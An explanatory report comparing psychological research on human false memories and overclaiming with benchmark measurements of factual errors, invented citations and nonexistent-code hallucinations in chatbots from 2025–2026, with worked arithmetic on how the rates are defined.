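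Deese had found much of the reason for these differences. He asked one group of people what each listed word made them think of, and used their answers to predict how often another group would falsely recall the missing word. The correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. People are thus most likely to "remember" a missing word when the listed words strongly suggest it. A language model's errors have a similar source, which supports Hinton's view of how errors arise.

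### Implanted memories of childhood

Loftus and Pickrell (1995) tested whether people could come to remember a whole event that had never happened. They collected real stories about each participant's childhood from a relative and added an invented one about the participant getting lost in a shopping mall as a small child. The participants read the stories, wrote down what they remembered of each and then discussed them in interviews. Most didn't remember the invented event, but a minority reported remembering some or all of it. Murphy and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and reported that a minority of their participants also formed a false memory.

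The size of this minority depends on what counts as a memory. One participant may say they must have been lost in the mall if their mother says so. Another may picture the mall after the interviewer asks them to imagine it. A third may describe the stranger who found them and say they remember it clearly. Only the third is clearly confabulating. The first has a good reason for a false belief and doesn't claim to remember the event.

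Research teams used different criteria for what counted as a false memory, so Scoboria and colleagues (2017) reclassified the transcripts of several earlier studies by one set of rules, which separated people who remembered the event from people who merely accepted that it had happened. Brewin and Andrews have argued that full memories are considerably rarer than the usual summaries of this research suggest. A few of the "false" memories may also be distorted versions of real ones, because many children do get lost and relatives don't know about every occasion.

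Even if researchers agreed on a rate, it would be weak evidence of how often people confabulate in ordinary conversation. Researchers told participants the false story, attributed it to a trusted relative, and had them think about it repeatedly. These experiments measure how susceptible people are to suggestion. The closest test for a chatbot would have a user insist that something false is true, since a plain factual question involves no such pressure.

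### Questions about things that do not exist

Surveys on invented topics are easier to score. Bishop and colleagues asked Americans whether the Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, should be repealed. Many people said they didn't know, but a substantial minority agreed or disagreed. Fewer people took a position when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

Asking people about topics that don't exist gives a closer match to a chatbot's failure-to-abstain share than memory tests do. Calculating that share normally requires setting aside the questions people answered correctly. Nobody can know anything about a nonexistent topic, so there are no correct answers to set aside, and every reply other than "I don't know" or "there is no such thing" counts as a failure to abstain.

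But an opinion isn't a factual claim. Someone who dislikes government power may assume that the "Public Affairs Act" increases it, and oppose the act for that reason. Their opinion is sincere, and their only mistake is to trust that the interviewer is asking about a real law. A better comparison would be to ask people what the act says or when Congress passed it. They would probably invent far fewer answers, since they can't infer a date from a general attitude toward government.

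The questionnaire by Schnider and colleagues, which included a question about the nonexistent Princess Lolita, asked for facts in this way. Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 fake questions, so they failed to abstain about 5% of the time. The sample was small, and the instructions and the choice of names may have greatly affected the result. Still, it supports Marcus's claim that healthy people seldom invent facts about something they have never heard of.

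Overclaiming tests mix invented topics with real ones. Paulhus and colleagues (2003) gave people lists of names, events and concepts and asked how familiar they were with each, without telling them which items were invented. Someone who claims to know many of the real items may be well informed or may claim to know everything, and the invented items help distinguish between the two.

Suppose that Anna claims to know 80% of the real items and 30% of the invented ones, while Ben claims 50% of the real items and 5% of the invented ones. (These figures are made up.) Signal-detection theory, which Paulhus and colleagues applied to such tests, separates knowledge from the readiness to claim it. If H is the share of real items a person claims and F the share of invented items, one common pair of formulas is:

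- Knowledge: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Caution: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and higher percentages become positive. Anna's knowledge score is about 1.4 and Ben's is about 1.6, although Anna claims to know far more. Her caution score is −0.2 and his is 0.8. Anna would make up for her lower knowledge score if listeners noticed only how many real items she recognized, much as a chatbot that always guesses does well on a test that counts only right answers.

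Overclaiming differs from confabulation. Some people claim to know an invented name because it seems familiar, perhaps because it resembles a real one. Others knowingly exaggerate to look well informed, which is closer to lying. People taking the test also only have to tick a box to say that a name is familiar, which takes less invention than writing a false biography.

On the same questionnaire, the failure-to-abstain share was 21% for patients with severe amnesia who had acted on false stories and 7% for the other patients with severe amnesia, though these differences could have been due to chance. The study can't show how common such behavior is among patients with memory disorders in general, because the researchers chose people with severe amnesia.

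Even the patients who confabulated most seriously left nearly four fifths of the fake questions unanswered. One patient in the study went to look for young children who had long since grown up, so a low score on invented names doesn't rule out serious confabulation about one's own life. Most people, patients included, remember nothing when asked about an invented name like Princess Lolita, but they remember a great deal when asked about their children, and some of it is out of date. This difference may also explain why healthy people are so cautious about unknown names and so confident about where they heard the news.

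### Why there is no single human rate

People do much better in studies that aren't designed to trick them. *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* found that 87% of the details witnesses gave in a first interview were accurate, as were 86% of those in a second. Only 40% of the details that contradicted the witness's other interview were accurate. Police detectives greatly underestimated the witnesses' overall accuracy, putting it at 46% for the first interview and 27% for the second.

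Witnesses probably do well partly because they can leave out what they don't remember, whereas a questionnaire asks for every detail. The students with the word lists could also leave words out, and they made few errors apart from recalling the missing words. Being able to leave things out therefore helps people a good deal, but not when a false memory feels like a real one.

Memory for the exact words of a book is weaker. In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, readers had to pick the right word at various points in a text, where a guess would be right half the time. Immediately after reading, they felt they remembered the word in 24% of cases, and 78% of those choices were correct. After correcting for lucky guesses, the researchers estimated that readers had truly remembered only 56% of these words. The error rate for these answers was therefore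 22%, or 44% if lucky guesses count as errors. A week later, the readers claimed to remember only 6% of the tested words, so they seem to have noticed that they had forgotten most of the wording.

*Visual perception of war images in Spanish TV news*, a 2025 study in which people looked at still frames from news programs, found a low rate of false memories. When a survey offered options that hadn't appeared in the images, only 6% of participants reported remembering them. But nearly a third of the answers about the images involved incorrect recollection or knowledge, so the 6% figure leaves out many of the errors people made.

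| Task | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented names and things | Fake questions that healthy people answered | 5% |
| News images (*Visual perception of war images in Spanish TV news*) | Participants who reported details that were absent | 6% |
| Eyewitness interviews (*Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*) | Inaccurate details in the first interview | 13% |
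| Words in a book (*Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*) | Wrong choices when readers felt that they remembered | 22% |
| Challenger, after 2.5 years (Harsch) | Students who scored 0 or 1 out of 7 | 34% |
| September 11, after ten years (Hirst and colleagues) | Details that did not match the first report, including blanks | About 40% |
| Lists that suggest a missing word | Lists on which students recalled that word | 40% |

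An average of these rates would be meaningless. Some are percentages of people, others of details and others of traps. The delay before the test ranges from minutes to ten years. Psychologists also choose tasks that interest them, and an experiment in which nobody made an error would tell them little about how memory fails.

None of the rates applies directly to everyday speech either. How often people confabulate there depends on how often they reach a gap in what they know and how often they fill it instead of admitting it. Most of these experiments create the gap and measure only whether people fill it. Someone who fills 40% of their gaps, but reaches one in only 5% of the questions they are asked, will confabulate in reply to 2% of questions. If the questions get harder and half of them reach a gap, the figure rises to 20%, even though the person still fills 40% of their gaps.

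People can limit how often they face questions they can't answer by talking about what they know and by sending others to someone better informed. Chatbots have less control over this because users ask them about every subject, often because they couldn't find the answer themselves. A chatbot could therefore give more false answers than a person in daily use, even if both made up answers to the same share of the questions they couldn't answer.

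No one knows how often people confabulate in ordinary conversation, because hardly anyone checks. There is usually no record to compare with a friend's holiday story, and listeners who weren't there can't tell which details are wrong. The reasons people give for their own choices are even harder to check, as the shoppers with the identical stockings showed. Researchers can check written work such as citations, news reports and medical notes against its sources, so it offers a better chance of measuring people and chatbots by the same rules.

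## Errors in answering factual questions from memory, across model generations

Everyday conversation leaves no record to check, but chatbots can be tested on thousands of questions with known answers. Developers and outside testers have collected error rates for several generations of models answering from memory. The leading models of late 2026 give fewer wrong answers per question than those of late 2025, but the decline across generations has been uneven. OpenAI's error rate on one test doubled in early 2025, and current models differ greatly in how often they say they don't know.

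### How the tests work

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. Wei and colleagues describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Human trainers wrote the questions. A second trainer answered each one without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the two disagreed. A language model scores a chatbot by comparing the chatbot's answers with the key and marking each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. Some faulty questions got through, so Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) made a cleaner set of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*, by removing duplicates and wrong answers and balancing the topics.

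PersonQA is OpenAI's in-house test of publicly available facts about people. OpenAI reports the results in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. OpenAI has not released the questions, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test or check the answer key.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The company says a program built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. It reports a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its "hallucination rate" is the failure-to-abstain share, with partly correct answers counted alongside abstentions in the denominator.

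The failure-to-abstain share, or hallucination rate, can rise even when a model becomes more useful and makes no more errors. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, the same 10 errors are out of 30, and the rate rises to 33%.

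### Why hard questions overstate everyday error

SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model failed in a screening round, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Error rates on it are therefore much higher than on ordinary questions. Suppose an older chatbot fails 100 of 1,000 ordinary questions, and a newer one fails 40 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900. The newer chatbot's error rate is 5% on all 1,000 questions, but 40% on a test made up only of the 100 that the older one failed.

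Artificial Analysis also makes its test harder over time. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, it removed "saturated" questions, which are too easy to separate the leading models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. As a result, published error rates could stay level while errors in ordinary use fall.

Reporters sometimes ignore this selection. In *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, Sims gives an estimate of more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour from the AI summaries above Google's search results. The startup Oumi had tested those summaries on SimpleQA for The New York Times and found about 10% of them wrong. The estimate applies that rate to all of Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces a summary and that ordinary searches are as tricky as SimpleQA questions. A Google spokesperson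 objected that the test doesn't reflect what people search for. It may still be a fair guide for someone who mostly asks about obscure facts.

Oumi's results also show how much search helps. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when they ran on Gemini 3. Sims reports that Gemini 3 without search had a hallucination rate of 28% in Google's own tests. That figure may include abstentions, because Google had published an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, which leaves about 28% for wrong answers and abstentions combined.

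### The rise with reasoning models and the fall with GPT-5

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI reported in the models' system card that o3 hallucinated on 33% of PersonQA questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older reasoning model o1.

But o3 also gave more right answers than o1. If OpenAI's figures are all shares of the total number of questions, o3 attempted 29 more questions in every 100 than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. The smaller o4-mini also attempted far more questions than o1, but got fewer right.

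OpenAI's error rates fell again with GPT-5 in August 2025. The GPT-5 system card compares the new models with o3 and o4-mini on SimpleQA, without web access. The scores below are comparable within each test but not between the two. The last column is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
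| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 (thinking) | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 (thinking, mini) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The full GPT-5 model gave six fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o3 but only one more right answer, so most of the drop in errors came from declining to answer more often. This pattern is much clearer in the smaller models, where the smaller GPT-5 model gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and slightly fewer right ones.

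OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 51 more questions in every 100 than the small GPT-5 model but got only two more right. This supports Alexander's view of chatbots as shameless guessers, because OpenAI apparently removed most of the errors without teaching the model any more facts. The improvement was easy to make because o4-mini knew the answers to only a quarter of the questions but abstained on just 1% of them, and a developer can make that correction only once.

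### From Claude 4.1 Opus to GPT-6 Astra

AA-Omniscience is the better test for following several developers over time, because one outside company runs it on everyone's models. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Claude led because it abstained more, with a failure-to-abstain share of 48%, while the other two scored well because they answered more questions correctly.

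Artificial Analysis has since published net scores for newer models, along with the accuracy of the most accurate ones. The remaining figures follow by arithmetic. Let R be the share of right answers, W the share of wrong answers, N the net score and h the failure-to-abstain share, all written as fractions. Then:

- W = R − N
- h = W ÷ (1 − R)
- R = (N + h) ÷ (1 + h), when only N and h are known

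The table applies these formulas to scores on the original 6,000 questions. Because the published scores are rounded, the calculated shares can be off by about a point, and the last column by about three points. GPT-6 Astra was not among the three most accurate entries in September 2026, so its accuracy was at most 65%. The limits in its row are based on that figure.

| Model | Listed | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Failure-to-abstain share |
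|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov. 2025 | 5 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mar. 2026 | 16 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar. 2026 | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr. 2026 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept. 2026 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept. 2026 | 44 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at least 14% | at most 60% |

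Google's models improved first by becoming more accurate and then by abstaining more often. Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the test launched, mainly because of its higher accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* puts its accuracy 14 points above that of Grok 4, the previous leader in accuracy. But it hardly ever abstained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate and gave little more than half as many wrong answers, nearly all because it abstained more often. The Decoder reports that the hallucination rate fell 38 points between the two models, which agrees with the table after allowing for rounding.

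OpenAI's gain between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also came mostly from fewer wrong answers. The net score rose by 24 points, and better accuracy can explain at most 8 of them. Astra must have abstained, or given partly correct answers, at least twice as often as GPT-5.5. Its accuracy probably rose too, but the published figures don't show by how much.

Anthropic's best models went in the opposite direction. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, the share of right answers nearly doubled, and the share of questions with neither a right nor a wrong answer fell from a third to less than a tenth. Claude Opus 4.7, with a net score of 26 in April, was in between. Fable 5.1 gives fewer false answers per question than Claude 4.1 Opus did because there are far fewer questions it can't answer, but when it can't answer, it is much less likely to abstain. In Anthropic's own tests, the more knowledgeable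 Mythos 5 likewise abstained far less often than Claude Sonnet 5.

The best net score on these questions rose from 5 to 44 in ten months without dropping along the way. But the leading model's share of wrong answers rose from 31% with Claude 4.1 Opus to about 40% with Gemini 3 Pro, before falling to 22% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and at most 21% with Astra. Gemini 3 Pro still took the lead because its extra right answers outnumbered its extra wrong ones, so the net score alone did not show the increase in wrong answers.

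### The 4.2% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis warns that scores on it are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Most models score lower on the new version, although Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. The results from October 2026 onward therefore belong to a new series.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The article was published on November 13 and cited Artificial Analysis data from November 7. On November 1, however, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a rate of 11% for Carbon and 4% for a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

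A second run of the test is unlikely to explain the gap. Carbon's rate is based on the roughly 1,240 questions it did not answer correctly, so chance alone would rarely move it by more than three points. The 45% cutoff also suggests that the figure is Argon's. Argon was not among the top three net scores, so its net score was at most 46, which with a hallucination rate of 4% means its accuracy was at most about 49%. A 45% cutoff is just low enough to include Argon but well below Carbon's accuracy of about 59%. Voss most likely attributed Argon's figure to Carbon, although Artificial Analysis could have changed Carbon's entry between November 1 and November 7.

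Voss also described the 4.2% as a rate "on factual questions", but it is a failure-to-abstain share, which counts only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Multiplying it by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions that the model gets wrong. A model with a rate of 4.2% that gets half the questions right gives a wrong answer to 4.2% × 50%, or 2.1%, of all questions, so Argon's wrong-answer share is probably about 2%. Carbon did not answer 41% of questions correctly and has a rate of 11%, so its wrong-answer share is about 4.6%. Voss's 4.2%, read literally as a share of all factual questions, is therefore almost right for Carbon, but only by coincidence.

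Voss made the same mistake about an older xAI model in that article, writing that "Grok 4.2" hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed 22% as the failure-to-abstain share of a version of Grok 4.20, so the share of all questions the model got wrong must have been lower.

The next table compares the two Google models with Anthropic's leading models on version 1.1. The limits for Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 again come from their absence from the top three. Argon's share of wrong answers is based on the assumption that its accuracy was at least 45%.

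| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Failure-to-abstain share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 46 | at most 49% | about 2% | at least 49% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | at most 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the list, but it gave a wrong answer to more than two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Per 100 questions, it gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, Carbon scores about 58.6 − 4.6k per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22k. Carbon scores higher when k is above about 0.54, meaning that a wrong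 answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon overtakes Carbon only when k is roughly 4 or more.

Carbon appeared only weeks after Argon. It answered at least ten percentage points more of the questions correctly, but it also gave about twice as many wrong answers. Google says Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Argon, according to News' *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The two results can both be true, because Google's figure comes from internal tests and appears to measure whether the model admits that evidence is missing while it works on a task, rather than whether it recalls facts correctly.

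Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate" in its headline. The article bases this on Carbon's net score of 54, which also rewards knowledge. Argon had a lower hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' own measure.

A low hallucination rate alone is not much of an achievement, because a model can get one by declining to answer. On the original questions in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. It has only about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A model that small can't hold much knowledge, so it presumably declined nearly every question. Carbon is new in combining a low rate with right answers to well over half of a hard set of questions. No model in the earlier table came close to doing both, but Carbon was tested on different questions,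 so the size of the advance is uncertain.

### How far to trust the scores

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models and choose which results to publish and which older models to use for comparison. The blogger thezvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that hallucinations were down, according to Google's safety documents. But he complained that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always won. Selective comparison can make error rates appear to fall with every release, even if no single measure falls steadily.

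Artificial Analysis has less reason to favor one developer, but its pages contain oddities too. In March 2026, it listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which it had put at 48% four months earlier. An already released model is unlikely to have stopped making errors, so the zero was probably a mistake in the data. Gemini 3 Pro's net score also rose from 13 to 16 between November and March. Differences of up to three points between models therefore don't mean much, and GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by only one. The differences in how often models abstain are far too big to be errors of this kind.

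Models may also have seen the questions during training, which would make them look more knowledgeable than they are. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions of version 1.1. It reported an average difference of 0.2 points and a correlation of 0.991. Models had therefore gained no visible advantage from the published questions when the new version came out, though later models trained on newer text could gain one.

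Even when averages are reliable, a newer model can be worse on the questions that matter to a particular person. The researcher Monperrus asked several models about his life. GPT-5.1 gave two incorrect facts, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave none. A Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognized person of that name. Monperrus accepted this as correct but counted it as a different kind of failure because it gave no information about him.

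## Invented details in long answers, citations and summaries

A question from SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience has one short answer, so a chatbot can get only one thing wrong. Most chatbot answers are longer and make many claims, and the share that are wrong depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims about 0.8% of the time on prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, according to Aigazine. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked the same model research questions and checked its citations, and 75% of its claims failed the check.

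### Answers that must cite their sources

Fan and colleagues' test, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medicine, and 200 on programming. Most of the law questions come from an existing set that experts had verified. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them rarely cited and half with more than 1,000 citations. It wrote the medical questions from published treatment guidelines. After the chatbot answers, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

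A program built on a language model then picks out individual claims, searches for each cited source and reads its text, including PDFs. A claim passes only if the source exists as cited and supports it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a chatbot cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper says that the answers should not change over time, so the claim fails even though the paper exists and is cited correctly.

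Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge instead looks for packages or functions that do not exist and fails the whole answer if it finds one. The averages below therefore combine percentages of claims in three fields with percentages of answers in the fourth. To save money, the researchers used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the other three fields and checked up to five claims per answer.

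| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

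Larger and newer models did better within each family. Anthropic's small Haiku model failed on 80%, the mid-sized Sonnet on 66% and Opus on 60%. Reasoning before answering helped some models and not others. On the law questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46% of claims without reasoning and 26% with the most reasoning, while Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Models that reason more also write longer answers with more claims and sources, so they have more chances to make mistakes.

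These models all date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better. But even the best result with web search, 30%, is far higher than the error rates people usually associate with a search tool. The reason is clearer if we separate claims with a faulty reference from claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

On the research questions, 39% of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference without search, compared with 7% with search. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, search cut the figure from 28% to 6%. Subtracting these figures from the overall rates gives the share of claims that cited a real source but misreported its contents. With search, that share fell from about 45% to 23% for Opus but barely changed for GPT-5.2 Thinking, going from 47% to 46%.

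Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may then have described detailed findings from little more than a title and an abstract. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited research papers, so part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

The scoring is strict. For legal claims, the judge is instructed to fail a whole reference if one detail in the citation is wrong, and to fail a claim if its source supports only part of it. The instructions for research and medicine are similar. A real case cited with the wrong year therefore counts the same as an invented one. Some failed claims may also be true, with only the attribution wrong. That can still be confabulation, since "this paper found X" is false if the paper doesn't report X, but it usually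 does less harm than an invented drug dose.

The judge is reasonably good. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking ten research answers, and the judge's verdicts matched their joint verdicts on 97% of references and 88% of contents. The students agreed with each other on 93% of contents. Disagreements of this size are too small to explain error rates of 30% or 60%. The students had to read academic papers to check the answers, and the time this took suggests that few users would catch such errors.

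Fan and colleagues didn't have people answer the questions under the same rules, so HalluHard provides no human baseline.

### How errors carry over

In law, research and medicine, the models did worse in later turns of a conversation. Fan and colleagues think this is because a model rereads the whole conversation before each answer and treats its own earlier mistakes as fact. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, and most models repeated fewer than 10% of theirs.

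Repeated references probably explain only part of the increase, because most of the faulty ones were never repeated. Later questions may also be harder. A conversation about a court case tends to move from the general rule to the details of particular rulings, where a model's knowledge is more limited. This explanation is consistent with the programming conversations, where the error rate fell from turn to turn as requests narrowed from tasks such as building a program to tasks such as fixing one function.

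People also carry their errors forward, as Hirst and colleagues found with memories of September 11. They do so from memory, while a chatbot's earlier answer is part of the text it responds to. A user can therefore keep an error from being carried forward by starting a new conversation, which isn't possible with a human witness.

### Obscure subjects and fictitious ones

Fan and colleagues found that models invented answers more often about real but little-known works than about works that do not exist, for which they abstained more often. The test used 350 short questions about works of art and research papers. Some concerned real works, such as the dimensions of "Surface 6" by the painter Abir Karmakar. Others used the same wording for fictitious works, such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, who is also invented.

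The likely explanation is that a fictitious title doesn't appear in the training text and a model can detect that it is missing, whereas a minor painter appears a few times, enough to make the question look answerable but too few to supply the answer. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls this a "dangerous middle zone", where models fill in the missing details with the most likely ones.

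Healthy people likewise tend to admit they don't know invented names but confidently misremember how they heard important news. Both people and chatbots are more likely to confabulate about things they partly know than about things they don't know at all. This is good evidence for Hinton's comparison, at least for when errors occur. It also means that tests with invented names underestimate how often both confabulate about real things they partly know.

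### Requests for code that cannot exist

Programming seems to be an exception, since models readily write code that uses nonexistent software. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some were mathematically impossible, such as counting any number of different items exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package or feature that nobody had ever published. The right response was usually to point out the problem. They also wrote 91 similar requests that could be satisfied, to catch models that refuse everything.

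One study tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and collected 6,137 responses. The models produced baseless code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. The remaining responses were acceptable for other reasons, such as correcting a misspelled name. The best model failed on 23% of the impossible requests and the worst on 90%. In two thirds of the failures, the model gave the user no warning. The models wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 requests that could be satisfied.

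Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible tasks than nonexistent products. On requests that broke a mathematical or logical rule, the smallest models failed 84% of the time and the largest 32%. For nonexistent packages and features, the failure rate fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out that a task contradicts a theorem, but it can't tell by reasoning alone whether someone has published a particular package. For example, 16 of the 17 models explained how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that doesn't exist. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, added installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip.

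These results seem to contradict HalluHard, where models often abstained on fictitious works. The difference may be in the names. "Dotenv-vault-lite" looks like dozens of real packages, so it probably falls in the middle zone with the minor painters, while a made-up painting by a made-up artist doesn't resemble anything real. Dasu and colleagues found that models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time but went along with a correctly spelled fictional one 94% of the time.

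Presenting a task as routine work instead of a question also raised the failure rate by 21 percentage points. A request to "use this package" implies that the package exists, much as the survey question implied that there was a "Public Affairs Act". Trusting the person who asks is often sensible, but here it can be dangerous, because an attacker can publish harmful software under a name that chatbots tend to invent or accept, and wait for programmers to install it.

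The 54% figure doesn't measure how often coding assistants fail in normal work, because every request in that part of the test was designed to trick the model. Dasu and colleagues also count a response as a failure if the model warns that the package may not exist but writes the code anyway. Under the definition of confabulation used here, an answer with such a warning is closer to an honest guess.

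### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known examples of invented citations outside the laboratory come from court cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers submitted a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public list of court decisions worldwide that deal with such material, and it had hundreds of entries by the end of 2025.

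A list like this proves that the problem is real and affects people whose job includes checking citations. It doesn't give an error rate, because that also requires the number of filings people prepared with a chatbot, which nobody counts. Suppose courts found invented citations in 1,000 filings in one year. The rate would be 1% if people had used chatbots for 100,000 filings, but 0.01% if they had used them for 10 million.

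The count can also rise while chatbots improve. If the number of filings prepared with chatbots doubles and the error rate falls by a third, the number of bad filings grows by a third. The count would also rise if judges and opposing lawyers checked filings more carefully, even if the chatbots and their users didn't change.

Each entry also reflects a person's failure to check the chatbot's work, so the list leaves out every invention that a careful lawyer deleted before filing. To compare chatbots with people, we would also need to know how often lawyers working without chatbots cite cases that do not exist or misdescribe real ones.

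### Summaries of a supplied document

Chatbots do much better when the user gives them the text they need. The software company Vectara publishes a leaderboard of models that are told to summarize articles using only the information in each article. A program scores each summary from 0 to 1 for agreement with the article, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarize, but Vectara reports how often this happens and limits its main ranking to models that summarize at least 95% of the articles.

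The leading models had become hard to tell apart on the original 1,000 articles, so in late 2025 Vectara introduced a harder set of more than 7,700. It includes much longer texts and difficult ones, such as a manual for an electronic device. Error rates rose, especially on long and complex articles. The best model, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, failed on 3.3% of the articles. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

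Surprisingly, a small, cheap model beats the most capable ones, which usually do better in HalluHard. One possible reason is that models that reason more also draw more conclusions of their own, which the instructions forbid even when they are correct. If an article mentions Lyon and the summary adds that Lyon is in France, the addition is true but unsupported. The test therefore measures how closely a model sticks to a text, which is valuable in a summary but is not the same as avoiding invented facts.

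A rate per summary also looks worse than a rate per claim. If a summary makes ten claims and each has the same independent chance of being unsupported, a chance of about 1.5% per claim is enough for 13.6% of summaries to contain at least one unsupported claim. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 84% of claims in its answers to HalluHard's research questions, so measured per claim, the gap between that rate and its summary rate is even larger than the difference between the two percentages. Having the source at hand evidently prevents most inventions, although HalluHard's questions also require much more specialized answers.

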